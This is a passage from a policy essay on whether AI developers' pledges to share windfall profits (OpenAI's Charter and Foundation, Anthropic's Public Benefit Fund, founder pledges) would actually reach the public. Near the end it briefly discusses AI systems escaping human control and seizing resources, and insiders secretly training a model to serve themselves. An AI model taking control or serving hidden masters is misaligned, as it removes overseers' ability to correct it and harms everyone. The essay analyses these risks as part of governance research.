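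These conditions mostly protect safety and control, and none of them restored the cap. The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI, which Altman told the U.S. Senate in 2023 was explicitly reserved for it. Before the restructuring, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so OpenAI could in principle have decided not to sell it. Removing that exclusion may be a bigger change than removing the cap for a company that began with the idea that the technology should belong to the world.

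Shareholders other than the nonprofit can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain, which had opposed the plan from the start, called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first proposal.

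It also pointed out that the Foundation receives the warrant's extra shares only if the stock price rises tenfold within 15 years, which gives the body that can stop an unsafe release a financial reason to prefer speed. In the race models, a guaranteed share of the gains makes competitors more careful, but one that depends on fast growth could make the people meant to restrain the company less careful.

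The Foundation's spending has been small compared with its wealth. It announced $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but gave no date. In March 2026 it said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). That is less than 1% of its original $130 billion stake. American private foundations have to pay out at least 5% of their endowment every year, which on $130 billion would be $6.5 billion. Most of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, which it can't easily sell because the company is not yet listed, so the comparison will be fairer after OpenAI goes public.

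### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued to enforce the original promise, accusing the company of abandoning the charitable purpose for which he had donated. In March 2025 a federal judge declined to block the conversion while the case continued, and OpenAI completed it seven months later. A year later, the new structure was still in place and the company was planning its stock market listing.

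In a May letter to California's attorney general defending its conversion, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk and other powerful critics "stand to massively profit if OpenAI falters". Musk runs a competing AI company, so this is a fair warning about motive. But rivals are among the few who can pay for a lawsuit against a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The promise was meant to benefit everyone, yet ordinary people had neither the money nor a clear right to sue.

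### New principles in 2026

The attorneys general also required the new company to adopt the 2018 Charter as its principles for carrying out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this one of the state's key concessions. However, OpenAI did not write the Charter into the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain concludes that the promise to stop and assist a rival is therefore not legally binding.

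Six months later, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The document leaves out the promise to help a rival, though Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such collaboration could be valuable, but expecting it doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone. Desmarais (2026), reporting for Euronews, described the document as a sign that OpenAI was less concerned with AGI than it had been.

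Responsibility for sharing the gains has also shifted toward governments. In 2018 OpenAI promised to use its influence for everyone's benefit. Under the 2026 principles, governments "may need to consider new economic models" so that everyone can share in the gains, while OpenAI helps by making AI cheap and widely available. Altman does commit the company to resist concentrating power in the hands of the few. He also writes that OpenAI must be prepared to change its positions, and promises to be open about when and why it does.

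OpenAI left the Charter on its website, so it has two sets of principles and no published rule for choosing between them. Altman has said that AGI will probably arrive during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. If he is right, some project could meet the Charter's two-year test by early 2027, and which set OpenAI follows could then matter.

### Anthropic's founders and employees

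When they set up the company, Anthropic's founders each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The final prospectus for its November 2026 stock market listing describes the pledge as voluntary, revocable and not legally binding. 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026), a Japanese news report on the prospectus, adds that the timing, amount and recipients will depend on each founder's circumstances, taxes and the market.

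The founders may still keep their pledge. They made it publicly and early, when it cost them little, and breaking it would embarrass them. But they are now among the richest people in the world, and outsiders cannot make any of them pay.

Anthropic also matches its employees' giving by issuing one new non-voting share for charity for each share an employee promises to donate. About half the staff take part. The programme cost $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, roughly 6% of Anthropic's operating expenses. The company issued 30.6 million matching shares in the first quarter and another 28 million after September, together worth nearly $4.9 billion at the listing price. Anthropic gives up equity each time an employee makes a pledge, whether or not the company later succeeds.

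### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced a third commitment on 18 October, a month before the listing. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) promised 5% of the company's shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by 50%. The fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits, or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI.

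The November prospectus records the first transfer as complete, so the company had presumably obtained the approval by then. The fund received 846,840,960 non-voting shares, worth $70.3 billion at the listing price of $83, which Anthropic (2026) confirmed when the sale closed. The 5% is a share of the June total, and new shares that Anthropic sold in November have since reduced it to roughly 4.5%. The fund has no automatic right to a top-up of the kind in Sanders's bill.

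The prospectus also gives the conditions for the additions. The first step is at $124.50, 50% above the listing price, and each later step is 50% above the one before. The stock has to close above a step on at least 90 of 120 consecutive trading days, and its average price over the ten trading days before the transfer must also be above the step. The stock closed at $88.91 on its second day of trading, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), so it would have to rise another 40% to reach the first step.

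If the price rose tenfold, it would pass five steps, and the fund could own up to 15% of the company. A hundredfold rise would pass eleven steps and allow up to 27%. As in the Windfall Clause's schedule, the fraction rises as the company becomes more successful, but the board has only approved the framework and will decide each time whether to transfer anything. If it never does, the fund will have its original 5% or less, however large the company grows.

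The later transfers are much less certain because Anthropic's directors can choose whether to make them. Two percent of the company would be worth about $42 billion at the first step and about $213 billion at the fifth. A Windfall Clause would bind a board before any windfall was likely, but Anthropic's directors will decide on each gift when it is already worth that much, with shareholders watching. They have more freedom than most boards because directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains. This duty allows them to make a gift but doesn't require it.

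The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic's board decides what the fund pays out until it approves separate rules for the fund. After that, named managers will decide. The first four are Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, its president Daniela Amodei, their co-founder Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust that elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic has said it will publish the rules in the coming months. Until then, the board can apparently change them as it likes.

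Anthropic's fund is a subsidiary, so the company has not yet parted with the shares the fund holds. If Anthropic paid a dividend, the fund's portion would stay within the company. The public gains only when the fund gives away the shares or the money from selling them. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, is a separate charity supervised by two attorneys general, so its 26% stake has left the company's ownership, even though most of the same directors oversee both.

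### Critics and supporters

Most of the criticism in Pollard and Grantham-Philips, an Associated Press report published two days after the announcement, was that the plan was vague. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, thought it was more a statement of what Anthropic intended to do than a step it had taken. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, accused Anthropic of "playing games" by seeking public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure. Phil Buchanan, head of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but said he would not get too excited until he saw evidence. He also warned the company against the "arrogance" of earlier technology magnates who assumed that success in business had taught them how to give money away.

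The fund received its shares in the November transfer, which partly answers Mittendorf. Marcus's objection about control still stands. A limited liability company has to disclose less than a charitable foundation and has no minimum payout. If the 5% payout rule for foundations applied, Anthropic's fund would have to distribute about $3.5 billion a year.

Anthropic says it chose this form for its flexibility. Mittendorf agrees that such a company can make payments to individuals that a charity could not, which matters if the aim is to help displaced workers directly. But he adds that payments outside conventional charity make it harder to judge whether the public is benefiting. Anthropic has also ruled out using the fund's shares in the company for lobbying or political donations. This removes one of Larks's worries about a chief executive directing the money, but not the broader one, since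 three of the first four managers are founders.

Announcing the plan before the listing also gave investors notice of it. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told the AP that this helped them "know what they're buying". The company warns in its prospectus that decisions made for the public benefit may lower revenue, raise costs and reduce earnings per share, so anyone who bought at $83 will find it harder to complain about later gifts.

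Anthropic says the fund, the founders' pledge and the employee scheme together commit about 20% of its shares to the public good. The fund accounts for only about a quarter of that. Most of the rest presumably depends on seven founders keeping a promise they can revoke.

### Other developers

On 19 October, the day after Anthropic's announcement, Musk promised to give children some of his shares in SpaceX, which also develops AI. This is a personal gift, so SpaceX owes nothing.

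The founders of Google and Meta made older promises that were not about AI. When Google went public in 2004, its founders told investors they intended to devote about 1% of its equity and profits, "in some form", to philanthropy. In 2015 Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pledged 99% of their Facebook shares over their lifetimes. They used a limited liability company that they controlled, the form that Anthropic later chose for its fund.

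In China, Alibaba and Tencent, which both develop large AI models, each pledged 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) to social programmes in 2021, while the government was pressing rich companies to support "common prosperity". The sums were fixed, so they would not grow if AI made either company much richer. The pledges also suggest that the Chinese government may not need advance promises from its companies, since it can press them for money whenever it wants.

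### How the pledges compare

Promises that companies carried out early have done better so far than promises that would take effect only after success. Anthropic has issued shares to match its employees' gifts, and the OpenAI Foundation holds its 26% stake. The return cap was the closest thing to a binding claim on a windfall, and OpenAI dropped it as the company's value rose towards the range where the cap might have mattered. One case is too few to estimate how often such promises fail, but it shows that a legal right to the money gives little protection if the people who hold the right also run the company.

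| Pledge | Size | Trigger | Recipients | Who can amend it | Who can enforce it | Anything paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter (2018) | No sum; help for a rival | A careful rival is close to AGI | All of humanity | OpenAI | Attorneys general, perhaps | No money promised |
| OpenAI return cap (2019–2025) | All profits above the caps | Investors reach their caps | OpenAI's nonprofit | OpenAI and its nonprofit, which ended it | The nonprofit; attorneys general | Nothing |
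| OpenAI Foundation's stake (2025) | 26%, plus a warrant of undisclosed size | None for the stake; a tenfold price rise for the warrant | Health, AI resilience and other causes | The Foundation's board, with notice to the states | Attorneys general | Shares received; at least $1 billion of spending planned for the year from March 2026 |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | 80% of each founder's shares | None; each founder picks the time | Each founder's choice | Each founder | Nobody | Left to each founder |
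| Anthropic employee matching | One new share for each share pledged | An employee's pledge | Charities | Anthropic, for future pledges | Unclear | About 59 million shares issued in 2026 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (2026) | 5%, and up to 2% more at each step | None for the 5%; 50% price rises and a board decision for the rest | Nonprofits or groups of people, not yet named | Anthropic's board | No outside beneficiary | Shares moved into the fund; no recipients named by late November |
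| Musk's SpaceX shares (2026) | Some of his own shares | None | Children | Musk | Probably nobody | Still a promise on 20 October |

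## Is the winner still uncertain?

When O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Windfall Clause in 2020, nobody knew whether any company would earn a windfall, or which one. Investors now expect at least one company to make very large profits. At its listing price in November, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion, although it had made an operating loss over the first nine months of the year. To give buyers a 10% yearly return without growing further, a company at that price would have to earn $150 billion a year, which is more than the $120 billion at which the 2020 schedule starts to apply. Predicting which company will win is much harder, and predicting which country will win is somewhat harder.

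### Three rankings, three leaders

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. The table gives the best score of each of the three leading American developers on three days this autumn.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | 58 | 57 | 50 |
| 28 October | 58 | 57 | 59 |
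| 18 November | 65 | About 62 | 61 |

Google gained nine points and took first place on the Intelligence Index in a day, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Within three weeks Anthropic had retaken the lead with a score of 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), and OpenAI had moved up to second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google then released its fourth model in seven weeks, which came third (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). A one-point gap means little, since the same Google model scored 59 in October and 60 in November.

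Other rankings put different companies first. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and AI research. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that Google holds the top three places on Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models, and that Anthropic's best model is seventh. Two rankings can also place the same two models in opposite orders. In September, GPT-6 Astra was five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that it was two points ahead on the index of the research group Epoch AI.

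Market values don't show who will win either. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, eight months before Anthropic's listing, and Google's AI work has no share price of its own. Computing power may be a better guide. Google designs its own AI chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from larger companies, so a developer with the best model today might not have the most chips to improve it with.

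### How long a lead lasts

Being first in November matters only if the leader tends to stay first. Suppose three companies are close, and each quarter the leader has a 70% chance of keeping its place, with the other two equally likely to replace it. Today's leader then has a 39% chance of being first a year later, slightly above the one in three expected by luck. If the quarterly chance were 95%, it would have an 82% chance of being first a year later.

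This autumn looks more like the first case. In September, Google released its first new top-range model in more than seven months, and it scored 23 points higher than the last one (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). The second case could arrive if AI does most of the work of improving AI, because a company with slightly better models would then improve them faster. Companies that wanted to bargain as near-equals would have to do so before then, and they may not get much warning.

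### The United States and China

American companies hold the top places in all these rankings, and the gaps between them are smaller than the gap between them and China's best models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46 on Artificial Analysis' index in late October, 12 points below the leader. It was the best open-weight model (one that others can download), although Moonshot had not yet released it. On the previous version of the index, the best open-weight model was only 3 points behind the leader.

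Part of that change probably comes from the new version of the tests, which relies more on private questions. Developers cannot train their models on these, so some models' old scores may have been too high. The 12 points also leave out any better model that a Chinese company keeps closed. On one test of office work, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat the Google model that took first place overall on 28 October.

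Ordinary users notice a smaller difference. The best Chinese model on Arena in mid-November was 22nd, with 1488 points to the leader's 1527. By the formula behind such ratings, a 39-point gap means that voters would prefer the leader about 56% of the time:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Chips may matter more than any of these scores. American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, and a company can copy a rival's method much faster than it can build a chip factory.

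So the United States is probably the favourite to develop transformative AI first, but that is not the same as being the favourite to control what follows. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union and never turned that lead into control. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the United States has an 85% chance of being first, and that whichever country is first has an 80% chance of winning a decisive strategic advantage before the other overtakes it. The American chance of winning is then

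0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.71

Even someone certain that the United States would be first would put its chance of winning at only 80%.

In Forethought's model, if the United States has a 71% chance of winning and both countries have logarithmic utility, both would accept an even split, and the surplus from a deal would still be about 93% of the total. With square-root utility, the United States would want at least 5,082 of the 10,000 units, so it would narrowly refuse an even split but accept 52 to 48 in its favor. On guesses like these, the condition for a deal between the two countries still holds, but it is no longer obvious that they would split the gains equally.

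### What a promise costs as the odds rise

A company's promise to the public becomes more expensive as success becomes more likely. A promise to pay 100 after a windfall has an expected cost of 1 when the chance of a windfall is 1%, and 30 when it is 30%.

Suppose a company will earn $2.4 trillion a year, starting in eleven years, if it succeeds. Under the 2020 schedule it would then owe $250.8 billion a year. At a discount rate of 10%, those payments are worth about $970 billion today if success is certain. If the chance of success is 1%, the promise costs $9.7 billion, and if it is 30%, the promise costs $290 billion, or about a fifth of Anthropic's value at its listing. A board could defend a $9.7 billion promise to its shareholders much more easily than a $290 billion one.

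The price of the promise can rise for every company because a windfall becomes more likely, or for one company because it pulls ahead. Suppose four equal companies have a 4% chance between them of producing a windfall, so the promise costs each of them 1. If the chance rises to 40% and they remain equal, it costs each of them 10. If one company then pulls ahead and has a 30% chance by itself, while the total stays at 40%, the promise costs that company 30 and the other three about 3 each. The company whose signature would be worth most to the public then has the most to lose by signing. The developers of late 2026 seem closer to the second stage than to the third.

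The higher price of signing would matter less if the benefits rose with it. Bova and colleagues, who found that informed companies rarely want to withdraw from a clause, also point out that if a company gains by signing, it gains no matter how unlikely it thinks transformative AI is. This is because the clause makes the race safer, and the danger it reduces becomes more likely as the windfall does. Their argument assumes that no company can earn a windfall without risking disaster. Goodwill from customers and recruits doesn't grow in the same way, so a board that would have signed in 2020 to improve the company's reputation has less reason to sign now.

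More people have paid for a claim on the same profits. About a tenth of Anthropic belongs to investors who bought new shares in the November listing. They knew about the public benefit fund when they bought, but a Windfall Clause signed next year would take profits they had already paid for, so they could reasonably object to it.

A promise that applies only to a windfall costs a lender almost nothing, because the lender gets back its loan plus interest whether the borrower earns a billion dollars or a trillion. Lenders have more reason to resist gifts made before a windfall, when the company might need the money to repay its debts, and loan agreements often restrict such payments.

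### Why the pledges came in 2026

No AI company signed a Windfall Clause when it would have cost very little. In 2026, Anthropic transferred $70.3 billion in shares, OpenAI held talks about a 5% stake for the government, and Musk promised SpaceX shares for children. If uncertainty made promises cheap, we would expect companies to have made their biggest ones years ago.

The recent pledges are larger in today's money but smaller as a share of any windfall. OpenAI's old cap might have given its nonprofit most of a $10 trillion payout, whereas 5% of the shares would bring it $500 billion. OpenAI made that promise when success looked remote and later dropped it. This is stronger evidence for the argument that such promises are easier to make early than the number of recent pledges is against it.

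The 2026 pledges are only partly ex ante. Nobody knows what Anthropic's shares will be worth in ten years, so the fund has a claim on uncertain gains. But the shares were already valuable when the company gave them, and any later transfers will be ex post gifts. Rivals also do not insure one another under these pledges. If OpenAI won everything, Anthropic's fund would still hold shares in Anthropic but would have no claim on OpenAI's gains.

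Political pressure explains the timing better. Suppose a company sees a one-in-five chance that Congress will take half its shares, as Sanders proposed. Giving away 5% pays for itself if it cuts that chance to about one in ten. This is true whether the company is likely to win or lose the race, so the explanation doesn't depend on uncertainty about the winner. Anthropic's stock market listing also gave it a deadline, since a gift announced afterwards would have surprised its new shareholders.

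The motives may not matter much to the people who receive the money. If public pressure can get a company to share after it has become rich, uncertainty about the winner is less necessary than supporters of advance agreements suggest. But such pressure works only while a legislature can threaten the company, and no legislature can threaten both the United States and China.

### Openings between governments

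Chatham House (2026), a London think tank, argued in March that the politics and economics of AI make international coordination close to impossible, with the United States and China each putting national advantage first. It advised states and companies to prepare for an AI crisis that might break the deadlock. Such a crisis could help governments agree on safety rules, but it may come too late for a sharing agreement because it might also show which country is ahead.

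Britain wants to try for a global agreement on AI before a crisis. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the country as an "honest broker", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027, and Burnham hopes the group will agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI.

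*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails for the compact. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

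None of the four deals with who gets the gains. Burnham wants an agreement that keeps AI working for humanity's benefit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), which is about as specific as the Asilomar principles. The emphasis on control is understandable, because Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, had just warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

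Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) notes that Britain needs both the United States and China on board with its plan. They are the two countries least inclined to accept limits. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting an international agreement ahead of its own AI law. Slow talks would therefore leave it without either.

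A promise to share the gains might make the compact easier to sign. Strict limits on development could keep China in second place, and its government would have good reason to ask for something in return. Most other members have little chance of winning the race and would get nothing from a private deal between the two leaders, so they have an interest in raising the subject of sharing. Independent checks and incident reports would also give governments some practice at the inspections that a sharing treaty would need. But an argument about money could cause an already difficult safety agreement to fail.

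The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The least demanding way to add sharing to them would probably be Bostrom's 2014 suggestion that states divide any output above 90% of the world's total. No country is near that level, so each government would give up very little by making this promise now.

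## Will the signers be the ones in control?

Burnham's compact would bind governments, but so far only companies and their founders have promised to share the gains from AI. Their promises will matter most if the same companies end up deciding what happens to advanced AI and its proceeds. A rival that promised nothing might be in control instead. A government might take over or direct a signatory, new owners or managers might replace the people who signed, or a few insiders might gain control. It is also possible that nobody will control the AI.

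### Rivals that never signed

The company that ends up in control will quite likely be one that has promised nothing. Google briefly had the top-scoring model in October, and its main promise to share dates from 2004. At SpaceX and Meta, only the people in charge have promised anything. China's strong developers include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, and the last two have pledged only fixed sums.

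A company that signs such an agreement may not end up in control of advanced AI, and Anthropic takes this possibility seriously in the filing for its stock market listing. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, the company's central plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

If a rival came out ahead, a signatory's pledge would still hold, but the public would own part of the losing company. This is a good reason to want the public to have the same stake in every leading developer, as Altman reportedly does.

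### A government that takes charge

A government can contest a company's control of its AI without seizing the company. The clearest example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using its AI model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth told his department to include an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. That month Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026).

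In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. One reason was that Anthropic could alter the model's safeguards and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Another was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Officials feared that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the officials had misunderstood the episode.

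A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges replied that it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered only deliberate sabotage, not a contractor's openly stated restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

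In August a federal court in California set aside a separate designation that the Pentagon had made under a narrower law. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, arguing that the September ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

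The ruling let the Pentagon stop buying from Anthropic, but it gave the government no control over the company. Anthropic kept its model, its terms and its other customers, and investors still valued it at about $1.5 trillion two months later. A smaller developer that depended on federal contracts would find it much harder to refuse the government.

Washington has also been buying into companies. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts equity stakes in 40 companies and describes them as bids for control. Trump has said AI developers could be next. Some commentators want to go further, including Ackerman (2026) in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Government direction through contracts and shareholdings seems likely to grow, since it has already begun. A full takeover seems much less likely unless there is a war or a serious accident.

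A promise to share profits would still hold if the government directed a company's work, but much of the value of military AI never becomes profit. If the government took over the company, the Constitution would require it to pay fair compensation. A charity that owned $70.3 billion of Anthropic's shares would receive roughly that amount in cash and lose its claim on later gains. Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund would do worse, because the company owns the fund and the government would acquire both. The holder of a Windfall Clause might also get very little, since a contract that pays only after a windfall is not worth much beforehand.

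### New owners or managers

AI companies can change hands quickly. Musk's xAI merged with his social network X in 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company less than a year later. A binding contract would normally survive such a merger, because the new company inherits the old one's debts. It would also survive a change of chief executive, but a voluntary pledge might not survive either event. If one of Anthropic's founders died before giving away the shares they had pledged, the heirs would owe nothing unless the founder had arranged otherwise.

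A buyer could not take over Anthropic without its founders' consent, because they control more than half of the general vote. According to *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company's charter before the listing also required it to give its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of its directors, five days' notice before transferring stock with at least half the votes. Five days is a short time for trustees with other jobs to judge a sale that large.

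OpenAI's commitments are more exposed to new investors. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a good price and the company asked the attorneys general to change the terms they agreed to in October 2025. Managers who stay in control can also change their minds, as OpenAI's did about the cap on investors' returns.

### Anthropic's founders and trustees

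Small groups already control several AI companies. Mark Zuckerberg has super-voting shares at Meta, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes. Anthropic divides control between two groups, and neither needs to own much of the company.

Seven of Anthropic's founders jointly own a company that holds a single special share. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters but no claim on profits, and new investors cannot dilute its vote. The founders decide by majority, so any four can direct the whole 50.1% (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If most of them cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of ordinary shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share ends if fewer than three of the seven remain in the group for 90 days.

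The seven also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, which together make up roughly 9% of Anthropic. They could keep or break their pledge to give away 80% of their equity without losing any control.

The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three. One of the trust's five seats is empty. The four trustees are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They choose their own successors and, according to Zinner, serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

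The trust limits the founders' control of the sharing plans, because Anthropic's board decides what the Public Benefit Fund pays out and whether it receives more shares. The founders could cancel the payments only with the support of at least one director the trust had chosen. OpenAI's nonprofit offered much weaker protection for its claim to the windfall, since largely the same people were on both sides. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trustees look better suited to overseeing a company than to judging AI safety. If enough founders leave, he expects the trust to end up running Anthropic.

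The right to choose directors does not guarantee control either. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but pressure from employees and investors brought him back within a week. Anthropic's trust has no authority over daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If managers and engineers secretly trained a model to serve them, they would not need a shareholder vote, and the trustees might find out too late. The sharing pledges would remain in force, but they would cover only money, not the power those insiders had gained.

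### AI that nobody controls

No one has a reliable estimate of how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI. But Anthropic warns investors in its filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger.

If an AI system took control of the world's resources, no pledge would be kept, because no signer would be able to pay and no court could enforce payment. A sharing agreement can help only before that happens, by reducing the pressure to skip safety tests.

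In a less drastic case, companies might keep their legal ownership while AI systems made decisions that no manager could follow. Payments could continue, since the instruction to pay a fixed share of profits is simple. Checking that the profit figure was correct might be much harder.

### How much the pledges would deliver

To estimate how much of the gains the pledges would deliver on average, take each possible controller, multiply its chance of control by the share it pledged and by the chance that it complies, and add up the results:

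Share delivered = Σ (chance of control × share pledged × chance of compliance)

Suppose two companies have each pledged a generous 20% and nobody else has pledged anything. The chances in the table are guesses, used only to show the method.

| Possible controller | Chance of control | Share pledged | Chance it complies | Share delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signatory, under the people who signed | 15% | 20% | 70% | 2.1% |
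| Second signatory, under the people who signed | 15% | 20% | 70% | 2.1% |
| New owners or a small group inside either signatory | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.4% |
| American rivals that never signed | 20% | 0 | – | 0 |
| The US government | 20% | 0 | – | 0 |
| China's government or a Chinese company | 10% | 0 | – | 0 |
| AI that nobody controls | 10% | 0 | – | 0 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | **4.6%** |

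Both companies promised the public a fifth of the gains, but there is a 77% chance that neither will be in control, in which case the public would get nothing. On average, the public would therefore receive less than a twentieth of the gains. Even if both companies had pledged everything, the average would rise only to 23%.

The estimate could be too high. A signatory that has just won a decisive advantage has the strongest motive to break its promise, so it may become less likely to comply as its power grows. The estimate also depends on the gains being equally large whoever controls them. If they were twice as large under government control, the share delivered in the example would fall to about 3.5%.

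Larger pledges and wider coverage have different effects:

| Change to the example | Average share delivered | Chance that the public gets something |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 23% |
| Both signatories double their pledges to 40% | 9.2% | 23% |
| A law also takes 10% from the American rivals, with a 90% chance of compliance | 6.4% | 41% |
| Both governments promise 20%, with a 50% chance of compliance | 7.6% | 38% |
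| Every controller except uncontrolled AI owes 20%, with a 70% chance of compliance | 12.6% | 63% |

Doubling the pledges would raise the public's average share more than either the law or the government promises would, but the public would be just as likely to get nothing. If the money is for people who would otherwise lose their livelihoods, covering more of the parties who might end up in control is probably worth more, because going from nothing to 10% would help those people far more than going from 20% to 40%.

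### Promises that follow the asset

Some commitments can still hold after the person or company that made them has lost control. The next table compares five ways to make such commitments. It leaves out uncontrolled AI because none of the five would work against it.

| Commitment | Rival that never signed | Government takeover | New owners or managers | Small group inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares already given to an outside trust | No | Cash for the shares, but no later gains | Yes | Yes, though the group could withhold dividends or dilute the shares |
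| Licence conditions | Only if it uses the licensed technology | Weak | Yes, if an outside body can enforce them | Only against customers |
| Duties on successors | No | Weak | Yes | Only if the group moves the assets elsewhere |
| National law | Yes, within the country | Lasts until the government repeals it | Yes | Yes |
| Treaty | Yes, in member countries | Yes, if the government honours it | Yes | Yes |

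Shares work best if they have left the company. The shares in Anthropic's fund have not, and the company doesn't count them as outstanding in its accounts, according to the filing quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). A buyer of Anthropic would get the fund along with the company. If an outside charity held the same shares, the buyer would have to pay the charity for them or accept it as a part-owner.

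Even shares held by an outside trust are tied to the company and not to its technology. If the company sold its best model to another firm, the trust would benefit from the sale price but have no claim on what the model earned afterwards.

Licence conditions can attach a sharing duty to the technology itself. A developer could require every business that used its model to pay a share of any windfall the model produced. But a customer can refuse the terms if it has other suppliers, as the Pentagon did. Conditions would also be hard to enforce on a model that anyone can download, and they could not bind someone who stole the model. They might work better on chips, because few factories make the most advanced ones. A government could license chip exports only to buyers who accepted a sharing duty, which might reach foreign developers that would never sign a pledge. But the United States would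 first have to be willing to sell China the chips it now restricts.

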